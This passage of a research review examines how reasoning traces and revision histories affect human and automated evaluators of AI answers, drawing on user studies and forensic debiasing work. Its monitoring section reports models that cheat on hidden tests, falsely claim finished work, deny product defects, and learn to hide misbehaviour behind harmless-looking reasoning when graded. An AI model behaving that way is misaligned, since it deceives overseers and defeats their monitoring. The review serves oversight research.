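People who missed a planted error trusted the model almost as much as people who had read a sound trace (average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23), while those who caught it gave an average rating of 1.99. Missing the error may not have caused the higher trust, because people who already agreed with the verdict may have looked less hard for faults, and agreement was positively correlated with trust. The experiment also can't show whether a trace is better than none, since everyone read one.

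### A confident tone

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust hardly changed.

These percentages seem to include the sound traces, since they average 46%, while people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed traces. So a confident tone may have made readers less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. Either way, an evaluator would miss more faults. The drop was largest for missing steps, which readers were already bad at noticing.

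A statement of the model's confidence can also affect whether people accept its answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people short factual questions with an AI's answer and its reasoning, and sometimes added a sentence expressing certainty or doubt. The sentence carried no information about whether the answer was right. People accepted 96% of answers when it expressed certainty, 91% when it was absent and 84% when it expressed doubt. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only on request had no significant effect.

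The phrasing of a critique in a revision history could therefore matter as well as its content. Overseers might judge the same 6 g dose differently after reading "The dose is definitely fine" than after reading "the dose seems fine", even if the model had checked nothing in either case.

### The format people prefer

Lim and colleagues compared six formats, and one of the simplest worked best. They collected problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants had to say which step contained the error, or that there was none. The table leaves out two formats that few people preferred, the bare answer and one based on several attempts.

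| Format | Preferred overall | Error correctly located | Errors reported in sound traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan first, then carry it out | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then applied | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The plan-first format was the most popular, but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain steps. They rated the series of smaller problems best for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms. A company that chose a display by asking its evaluators which was most useful could therefore easily pick a worse one.

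The false-alarm figures are shaky because each participant saw only one trace in each format during this task, so the differences amount to a handful of judgements. The difference in locating errors is large enough to be more convincing, at least between plain steps and the plan-first format.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) reports that people found reasoning more useful and easier to use when the model divided it into self-contained, linked steps. This finding is about people's perceptions, which were misleading in Lim and colleagues' experiment. The links might still help in practice, because they let a reader trace a figure back to where it first appeared. A revision history could use the same kind of links to show where the 6 g came from.

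### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A revision history often contains a mistake that the final answer corrects. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by pairing the same answer with either sound or flawed reasoning. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The answer was no in both versions, but the flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California and then, "when we review the actual location", put it on the Atlantic.

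People accepted 94% of answers when the reasoning was sound and 86% when it was flawed. All the answers apparently matched the verdicts of a fact-checking dataset, so the flawed reasoning raised the false-alarm rate from 6% to 14%. This is some of the most direct evidence that an earlier mistake can lead people to reject a correct answer. The effect was modest, perhaps because many people could tell for themselves that the answer was right, and it might be larger with harder questions.

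Participants' comments suggest two reactions to an earlier mistake. Some became suspicious when the reasoning and the answer didn't match, and one wrote that the mismatch "made me more wary". Others liked seeing the AI correct itself. In the Miami example, nothing in the reasoning marks California as a mistake. Evaluators might react better if they saw a critique that identified the mistake and a revision that removed it, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

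Revision can also replace a right draft with a wrong answer, as it sometimes did in Stav and colleagues' self-correction experiments. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a rough equivalent of this in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They gave 24 professionals 15 AI responses to critical-thinking questions, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the responses, they left the analysis intact and planted an error in the conclusion, so careful readers could have noticed the mismatch.

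Participants correctly rejected an estimated 25% of the flawed responses when these were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. Friedman and colleagues see a possible advantage in medium length, but the evidence is thin. The intervals around the three estimates overlap, and each estimate covers only two or three flawed responses on average. The longest response was also just 150 words, far shorter than most reasoning traces. The low rates overall are more worrying, because people who miss a conflict between an analysis and the conclusion directly below it may well miss one between a draft and a final answer on separate screens.

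### Reading a trace to judge the model

An evaluator who wants to judge the model, rather than just its answer, may read the trace to find out why it gave that answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*) tested whether people can do this with simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the removed one. Eighty people then tried to identify which of four candidate sentences the later one depended on.

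Participants correctly picked the earlier sentence that mattered to a later one 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Even on questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the one that gives the distance is a natural choice.

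The test is harsh, because removing a filler phrase can change what the model writes next without changing its answer, and an evaluator rarely needs to know which sentence led to which. A trace in which the model compares 4 g with 6 g is still evidence that the correct limit came up. But an evaluator who concludes from the trace that the model chose 6 g because of a particular remark is probably guessing. Rerunning the model without that remark would be a better way to check.

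### Why the results differ

Differences in what readers could check probably explain more of the disagreement than anything else. Palod and colleagues' participants could barely judge the answers alone, so even an imperfect trace gave them some basis for judging them. In the second half of Chen and colleagues' experiment, people knew more than the AI, and reading its reasoning led them away from what they knew. The first half is especially informative because the same people did the same task without the extra rating, and reasoning helped a little. The DeepMind fact-checking experiment also fits this explanation, since the AI's reasoning and verdicts did harm when the AI was wrong.

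Whether reading the reasoning helps depends on the task, because only some errors are visible in the reasoning. A reader can find a calculation mistake in a particular step. In the hiring task, the AI could reason well from the information it had and still be wrong, and more careful reading would not have exposed the problem. Medical advice can fail in both ways. The trace would show a slip in adding up doses, but not a liver disease that the user never mentioned.

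The studies also measured different things. Park and colleagues and Lim and colleagues counted the errors people found in the reasoning. Finding errors is useful, but it differs from judging the answer, because a correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Evaluators who became very good at finding such errors might reject sound answers more often, as some of Sun and colleagues' participants did. Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people solved problems with help, which also depends on how much time and patience people have left for their own thinking after reading the trace.

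An evaluator who doesn't know the limit for paracetamol would benefit from reading a trace that mentions both 4 g and 6 g, because they could notice the discrepancy. But if the model assumes 6 g from the start and reasons carefully about everything else, the trace might be worse than no trace. The evaluator would see no sign of the error, and the sensible advice about cold remedies could make the answer seem more reliable.

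## What does automated monitoring of reasoning show, and does it carry over to people?

The best evidence for showing overseers more than the final answer comes from monitors, which are automated systems that read other models' reasoning. Researchers can give a monitor the final answer with or without the reasoning trace and compare its verdicts. The missing experiment would have a similar design, but with human readers and a separate draft instead of a trace.

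### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), measured how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, which they call monitorability. They work at OpenAI, and their tests are of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change one thing in the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model. In one, the model diagnoses a patient, and one version of the prompt includes the patient's own opinion of what is wrong.
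- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. When the model gets such a problem right, the monitor should be able to find one of those routes in what it reads.
- **Outcome-property tests** look for something the researchers can establish independently. If a programming task is impossible and the model's program passes every check anyway, the model must have cheated.

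In each test, the monitor saw either the model's actions and final answer, only its reasoning, or everything.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate (the hit rate) by its true negative rate (the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone):

score = TPR × TNR

A monitor that correctly judges 99% of the bad cases and 99% of the harmless ones scores 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The two imaginary evaluators with equal skill but different levels of suspicion would both score 0.36 (0.40 × 0.90 and 0.90 × 0.40).

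Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how much work a monitor would create for the people checking its flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are bad. The monitor that scores 0.9801 would flag 99 of them along with 999 harmless ones, so about one flag in 11 would be a real problem.

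### A complication in the intervention tests

In an intervention test, nobody can be sure which responses the intervention caused. Suppose the model gives the patient's suggested diagnosis 30% of the time when the prompt omits the patient's opinion and 60% of the time when the prompt includes it. The opinion must then account for at least half of the matching diagnoses, but the researchers can't tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor a perfect score for hits if it flags at least half of the matching diagnoses.

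Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, show that this is generous. The monitor might have flagged exactly the diagnoses that the model would have given anyway. If R is the smallest share of matching responses that the intervention can have caused, and T is the share of them that the monitor flags, the monitor's true hit rate lies between

max(0, (T + R − 1) / R) and min(1, T / R)

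With T and R both 0.5, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The range narrows when the model rarely gives the suggested answer on its own. If the patient's opinion raised the rate of that answer from 5% to 60%, R would be about 0.92. A monitor that flagged 90% of the matching diagnoses would then have a true hit rate between 89% and 98%. OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026. High scores on intervention tests are therefore best read as upper limits.

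### Results for each view

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did poorly to moderately well. Those that saw only the reasoning did significantly better, even though they had not read the final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that the reasoning was substantially more useful than the actions and answers in almost every setting.

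Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it needs more computing power. Guan and colleagues also asked models follow-up questions about their own behaviour, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before replying than when they saw only the reply.

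A weak monitor judging a stronger model did better when it had more time to reason, and the extra time helped more when the monitor could read the stronger model's reasoning trace. This is encouraging for human evaluators, who often know less than the model they are judging.

There were exceptions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was the least informative of any model tested, though its actions and answers were relatively informative. In tasks where the model's tools failed, some models falsely reported that they had done the work, and their reasoning showed no sign of this. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a false report requires no reasoning. While monitoring OpenAI's own training runs, they also found a few cases in which text in the final response misled the monitor, so more material does not always help even an automated monitor.

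All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have found the reasoning of other OpenAI models unusually easy to follow.

### Newer models reveal less

Results for more recent models are less favourable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that monitorability was significantly lower at most response lengths, even when the monitor could see everything.

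OpenAI stresses that its most worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But Astra has also become harder to monitor, so the drop could reflect better behaviour, less visible misbehaviour or both.

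OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that people can generally follow Astra's compressed reasoning, although it contains more unclear phrases than the reasoning of earlier models did. The institute also found that Astra can solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning, which could leave evaluators less to read. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors. The summaries available to customers were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattack tasks.

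### Why people may gain less

The tests mostly concern the model's conduct, such as whether a patient's opinion influenced a diagnosis or which theorem a model used. The reasoning unsurprisingly helps there, because the answer may hold little or no evidence of how the model reached it. Outcome-property tests come closer to judging an answer, because the property can be established from what the model did. Even these tests concern cheating, sabotage and false reports, whereas the evaluator of the paracetamol answer needs to know whether a dose is safe. A monitor that is excellent at spotting tampered tests might not recognise that 6 g is too much.

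The monitor also receives a precise question. In the intervention tests, the researchers tell it which change they made to the prompt and ask whether that change influenced the response. An evaluator who opens a revision history usually has to decide what to look for without such guidance.

Automated monitors can also read far more than people can. At ten minutes per task, a person would need 9,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, to read the 54,000 tasks in OpenAI's simulation. Monitors don't get tired, and longer traces gave them more information. A person reading a long trace may start skimming well before reaching the useful sentence.

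Experiments on people reading traces give some idea of how much of the benefit carries over. Palod and colleagues' participants would score 0.28 with the answer alone and 0.35 with the trace by the same formula. The trace helped them too, but they stayed close to 0.25, the score for a coin toss. These scores can't be compared with a monitor's because the exam problems were deliberately too hard for the participants. Tests of monitors also don't measure the unearned trust that people sometimes gained from reading the reasoning.

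Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a property of the model and the monitor together. They give the example of a faithful trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. A trace full of pharmacology is similarly of little use to an evaluator without medical knowledge.

### Automated judges are biased too

Like people, automated monitors can be biased. Companies also use language models as judges to score the quality of answers, and an answer's history affects those scores in ways that resemble human anchoring.

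The most relevant experiment is by Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Each judge saw each text under three conditions:

1. The text alone.
2. The text with a note that it was a revision.
3. The text with a note that it was a revision, the number of the attempt and a score from an earlier evaluation.

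The researchers picked the earlier score at random from values below 4, so it was unrelated to the text, but the judges could not have known this. The table compares the third condition with the first for four of the judges.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in share of texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
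| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points (could be chance) |

Seven of the eight judges gave significantly lower scores when they saw the earlier evaluation. None of the eight is a current leading model, and newer ones may behave differently.

It isn't clear that this is anchoring in the strict sense, where the judgement moves towards the number. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 for the text alone, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with an earlier score, but changing that earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. On a summary, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. The creative writing result looks more like a penalty for having failed before, similar to the one in Stelmakh and colleagues' study, where reviewers marked down papers they believed another conference had rejected.

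Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real messages that people had already checked against a company's rules. GPT-4.1 was asked to recheck messages that an earlier classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% when given only the message, 23.0% when also told that this was a second look, and 11.3% when shown the earlier, wrong verdict. Describing the task as a revision did no harm here, but showing the old verdict roughly halved the number of corrections. A warning to ignore the earlier evaluation prevented the loss of accuracy on messages that had originally been classified correctly, but it did not reduce the effect on the summary's scores.

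No judge in this experiment saw an earlier draft. The results concern verdicts on earlier versions, which are more like the critiques in a revision history than the drafts.

Earlier verdicts on unrelated items can also influence a judge. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models to judge programs, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgements that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". On average, the history moved the share of "no" verdicts about five percentage points toward the earlier verdicts. The shift was about twice as large for items the model was already uncertain about as for the rest. Five earlier judgements had the same effect as fifty, and mostly "no" histories had about one and a half times the effect of mostly "yes" ones.

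These figures need some caution because the formula in *AMEL* gives a positive number for a shift towards the earlier verdicts, while the results treat negative numbers as that shift, so the direction of the effect is clear only from Temkit's description. About 7% of the responses were also unreadable, and the effect nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about them. Temkit's remedy of starting a new conversation for each item is easy to apply in any case.

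Letting the judge check the facts may not be enough. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could use tools to inspect a finished database transfer. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, both with and without a false note from a supposed expert. When given the note, it still marked the transfer as failed. This is a single illustrative case, but it resembles an evaluator who looks up the 4 g limit, finds that the corrected answer is right, and still rejects it because of the critique.

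### When the draft earns a grade

So far, the reader's verdict has affected only what happens to one answer. During training, verdicts also change the model.

Suppose a model answers the paracetamol question twice in training, and both final answers correctly give 4 g. The first draft says 6 g, which the critique corrects, while the second doesn't mention a dose. A judge who reads only the final answers gives both the same score, but one who also reads the drafts might mark the first response down by 0.4 points, about as much as GPT-4.1 did when it saw a low earlier score. Reinforcement learning on the scores from the judge who reads drafts would teach the model to leave the dose out of its drafts.

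The same reward would favour a model that had learned to avoid the mistake, as the developer might hope, but also one that had merely stopped writing it down. In the invented example of the 2,000 model versions, unsafe drafts helped to identify bad training because badly trained versions wrote them eight times as often as the others. If training on the drafts reduced both rates to 1%, the drafts would look much better but would no longer help to identify the badly trained versions.

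Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), found that a monitor was better at catching cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when training penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged, models could learn to keep cheating while writing harmless-looking reasoning.

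OpenAI therefore tries not to grade its models' reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on reasoning and will keep reporting how monitorable new models are. However, it has graded reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. The evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about the accident.

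Such damage can be hard to detect if it is narrow. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model for uninformative reasoning in general, monitorability fell greatly in their tests. When they penalised it only for mentioning three particular topics, just one of 13 tests showed a decline, which was small. Rewarding only the final answer can also affect the reasoning indirectly, although Guan and colleagues saw no material decline in monitorability over two of OpenAI's large training runs.

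Reading drafts for an audit doesn't create this pressure, because the company gets the verdict but doesn't train the model on it. But if the company trains 20 versions and always releases the one with the cleanest drafts, it is selecting for clean-looking drafts, though much more weakly than if it had rewarded them throughout training. The safest arrangement is to have one group of people provide the training scores after seeing only the final answers, and a different group inspect the drafts.

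### Training models to stay readable

Some researchers now put pressure on reasoning deliberately, to make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how well it predicts the final answer, whatever that answer is. No monitor takes part in the training, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to satisfy. For a prompt x, a trace z and an answer o, the reward is

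r = (1 / length of o) × log [P(o | x, z) / average of P(o | x, z′)]

where the average covers all the traces z′ that the model wrote for the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four traces, and an answer that gives 4 g has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, and the logarithm of 0.8/0.3 is about 0.98. If the traces never touched on the dose, the four probabilities would be much the same and the reward would be close to 0.

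The reward estimates conditional mutual information, which Anwar and Bakker had used in their earlier theory to measure what a trace adds to the prompt. In that paper's experiments, they added it to training alongside a monitor's reward to keep the reasoning from becoming less informative. The new experiments test whether it can repair reasoning that has already become less informative. The researchers also limit how much the answer following a given trace may change, which discourages the model from giving its words private meanings.

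The experiments began with models whose reasoning had become misleading. One model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and another, acting as a customer service agent, denied that products had defects.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
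| Product defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Both the misbehaviour and the concealment declined. Multiplying the figures shows that undetected denials fell from about 34% to about 2% of the cases with a defect. Undetected cheating on the programs fell from about 85% to about 17%, which is still high. Rewarding the programming model for longer reasoning alone raised the share of cheating the monitor caught to only 3.9%.

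On harmful requests, some traces contained a plan to comply even though the model went on to give a safe answer. These abandoned plans misled monitors that had to predict the answer, just as a bad draft can mislead an evaluator about a good revision. Abandoned plans became less common after the training. This makes traces a better guide to the answer, but it may also remove some of the changes of mind that an evaluator would want to see when judging the model.

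Fu and colleagues trained models to state in their reasoning how something in the prompt had influenced them. They tried three training methods on three models, with three monitors for each. Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations when scored with the generous hit rate, and in 26 when scored with the lower bound. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30 points out of 100.

In one example, a product manager has to choose the main selling point for an app that claims to protect privacy but collects users' data. The untrained model wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive people, then recommended advertising the app's privacy. An evaluator who relied on that reasoning would have judged the model too favorably. After training, the model still made the deceptive recommendation, but its reasoning openly connected the choice to the pressure for downloads.

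Neither group tested whether people find the new traces easier to judge. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, score traces for whether an unaided human could fully understand them.

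## In what order and form should the history be shown?

Even a clear and accurate revision history can bias an evaluator who reads it before the final answer. A company can instead reveal the history after the evaluator has recorded a verdict, show only the useful parts, or give it to a different person. Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because information they need for one step of a case can distort their judgement in another.

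### Evidence first, context later

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes what may have misled them. A database search had already picked out Mayfield's print as similar. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first studying each one alone, and they knew that Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. The colleagues who checked the match knew what the first examiner had concluded. An official review found that confirmation bias had contributed to the error.

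Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure against such errors, which they call linear sequential unmasking. The examiner works from the evidence towards the suspect, never the other way round:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features.
2. The examiner records how confident they are in this analysis.
3. Only then does the examiner see the suspect's print and compare the two.
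4. The examiner may revise the first analysis, within limits, and documents every change.

An earlier version of the procedure allowed unlimited changes as long as examiners documented them. Dror and colleagues object that a record makes biased changes visible but doesn't prevent them. A ban on changes would go too far, though, because the suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real oversight. As compromises, they suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. It could also let examiners revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but send any change to a confident judgement to another examiner for blind review.

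In 2021, Dror and Kukucka extended the procedure to expert judgements that don't involve comparing two samples. Their version ranks each piece of information by its biasing power, its objectivity and its relevance to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5, where high ratings mean the examiner should see the information late or not at all. For another examiner's opinion of the same evidence, they suggest ratings of 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance. These ratings are informed by earlier studies but are not measurements.

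Showing evaluators a draft would require two sets of ratings, one for the answer and one for the model. The draft is some of the most relevant evidence for judging the model. But it could bias the rating of the answer, and is mostly irrelevant to that rating once evaluators have the final answer, so it belongs late in the process.

### Knowing someone else's conclusion

The worksheet's high ratings for a colleague's opinion reflect studies in which examiners tended to agree with a conclusion they already knew. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list such studies of novices and of experts in fingerprints, handwriting and ballistics. They also list one on DNA, but note that it was not a controlled experiment.

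A conclusion from a machine can have the same effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three possible matches. They judged a face as more similar when they believed the software had found it more similar, although the researchers had assigned this information at random. In that task, 74% of participants identified one of the three as the criminal, though all three were presumably innocent. The 74% doesn't measure the bias, since some people would have picked a wrong face without the software's hint.

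A revision history often contains an earlier judgment of the answer, such as a last critique that finds nothing left to fix. An evaluator who reads that judgment first is in much the same position as the examiners who checked the Mayfield fingerprint match, who knew that a colleague had already declared it a match.

### Is a later reveal enough?

It would be convenient if evaluators could read the draft safely as long as they read it last. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested this idea on 308 people, most of whom had no experience of the task. The participants read about a fictitious man serving four years in prison for raping a colleague, and used a standard scale to score his risk of reoffending. They then learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk, and said how closely their own assessment would follow it. The groups differed in what they knew:

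- One group saw only the facts they needed for the scale.
- Another also saw irrelevant facts about the case before using the scale.
- The remaining group saw the same irrelevant facts after using the scale but before making their own assessment.

The irrelevant facts led people to follow the score less closely, and seeing the facts later did not reduce this bias. The data were about 23 times as likely if the facts biased people as if they did not, and about six times as likely if the order made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

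In a critical commentary, Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, two of the researchers behind the worksheet, objected that their procedure would leave out irrelevant facts altogether, and that nobody tells a real assessor the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that psychologists who assess offenders have few rules about which facts to use, so irrelevant ones are hard to exclude. They had revealed the correct score to give everyone the same starting point. They accept that other parts of the procedure, such as documenting changes, still need testing, and that the tests should involve experts.

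Nobody in the experiment gave a final assessment before reading the irrelevant facts, which is its most important feature for AI evaluators. The equivalent would be an evaluator who reads the paracetamol answer, then the draft, and only then gives a first verdict. The results suggest that this order offers little protection. They are less informative about an evaluator who must record a verdict before opening the draft and justify any change to it.

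The experiment also measured how far people departed from a score, not whether their predictions came true. The case for the full procedure seems to rest mainly on evidence that context and order affect judgement, not on trials showing that it makes verdicts more accurate. A growing number of forensic laboratories use it anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed such procedures. A company that adopted one might therefore gain public trust well before it knew how much its evaluators had improved.

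### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

Experiments on AI advice have tested the stricter rule, in which people must decide before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these three "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think for themselves, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away.

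But the forcing functions also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a display by asking evaluators what they prefer.

Clinicians behaved similarly in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional judgement before seeing them. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer to finish the task, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed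 to a judgement.

In both experiments, deciding first seems to have made people more reluctant to accept advice in general, with no clear sign that they became better at telling good advice from bad. That reluctance would help if the last critique wrongly approved an answer, but it would do harm if the critique correctly pointed out the 6 g and the evaluator had already marked the answer as safe.

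In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI's reasoning swayed people even though they had all made their own decisions first. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final, so they had a reason to take the first one seriously. Because every group decided first, the experiment can't show how much worse the effect would have been otherwise. Participants could also change their decisions without giving a reason or facing a review. Dror and colleagues would restrict such changes.

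The experiment is therefore evidence against using an initial decision to protect the final one, but not against keeping the initial decision as a separate record. A company that wants a judgement of the answer that the draft hasn't influenced could use the verdict its evaluators gave before they saw the draft. Earlier drafts could still affect that verdict, because an evaluator who has read 50 alarming ones from the same model may be suspicious of the next answer before opening its history.

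### Making faults cheap to check

The form of the history matters as well as its timing. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong AI answers partly because checking them takes too much effort. In their first experiment, 340 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. For half of them, the AI also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

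The highlighted route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. People could solve the smaller mazes without much trouble, so the route saved them little work. In later experiments in the same series, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to check and when people earned more for a correct answer.

A route through a wall is visibly wrong, but a dose of 6 g looks much like a dose of 4 g. Putting the NHS limit beside the dose would make an error easier to see, because the evaluator would only have to compare two numbers. Showing the whole draft would not make it easier to see. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quoted evidence helped people more than an AI's reasoning and verdicts did.

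The table compares four ways to present the original paracetamol history, in which the revision adds the warning but keeps the 6 g.

| Form | What the evaluator would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full draft | The whole first answer, with 6 g and no warning | Takes time to compare, and may bias the verdict |
| List of changes | "Added: a warning about the cold remedy" | Leaves out the 6 g, which never changed |
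| Summary | "The model corrected a safety problem" | Can omit important details, and reads like a verdict |
| Passages to check | "Maximum 6 g a day: no critique covers this" | May make passages missing from the list look safe |

A list of changes is the usual way to compare two versions of a document, and it helps an evaluator confirm a repair. But it draws attention away from the faults that remain. Any fault that survived from the draft is in the text that did not change, so the evaluator would see the successful repair and nothing about the overdose.

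Software could instead give the evaluator a list of factual claims to check in the final answer, made up of those no critique had covered, with a reliable source beside each one where it could find one. The evaluator would learn which claims the critiques had not covered without reading the draft's mistakes or the critique's verdict. Most of the listed claims would be correct, so a long answer could produce a tedious list, and a company might restrict it to things like doses and legal deadlines. None of these experiments tested such a list.

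### Marks in the text

Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues (2026), in *DraftMarks*, tested a different display that puts the history inside the finished text. Their software uses symbols borrowed from paper to show how a person and an AI wrote something together. Masking tape covers passages the AI inserted, and smudges mark passages whose tone it changed. Eraser crumbs open to show the writer's instructions, and traces of glue show where the writer removed AI-written text.

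Seventy people whose jobs involve writing, such as teachers and journalists, received a 600-word essay about children's use of social media. Half saw the essay with these marks. The rest saw it with the AI's sentences highlighted and the full chat log beside it. Both groups then answered seven questions about the essay and how it was written.

| | Marks in the text | Highlighting and chat log |
|---|---|---|
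| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 4.29 | 2.86 |
| "I felt I had enough information to assess the author's writing process" (1 to 7) | 5.74 | 5.24 |
| Confidence in their own assessment (1 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.27 |

The people with the chat log felt nearly as well informed as the other group but understood much less of what had happened. Siddiqui and colleagues call this an "illusion of process understanding". Evaluators who receive a complete revision history in a separate window might likewise overestimate how well they know it.

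Three questions accounted for about three-quarters of the difference in scores. The marks raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 3–17% to 40–51%, so even with the marks, about half of the participants or more got each one wrong.

The experiment tested whether people understood how the text was written, not whether they could tell if its claims were true. The text was also written by a person working with an AI, so the marks showed readers who had written what, whereas in a model's revision history the same model wrote everything. Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest that readers who see that a passage was revised several times might trust its reasoning more, which would be a mistake in the paracetamol case.

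Before the marks were built, 21 readers described what they wanted to see. Teachers wanted a detailed history so that they could assess how a student had learned. Academic reviewers wanted very little of it and preferred to concentrate on the ideas. This difference resembles the one between judging a model and judging an answer, which suggests that a single display may not suit both tasks.

### Two evaluators with different files

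The company could instead have different people make the two judgements. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) recommends a similar separation, called compartmentalization, throughout the justice system. For example, someone who collects fingerprints at a crime scene learns a great deal about the case, so a colleague who has not been there should compare the prints. Likewise, one judge could decide whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence, and another could preside over the trial without having seen it.

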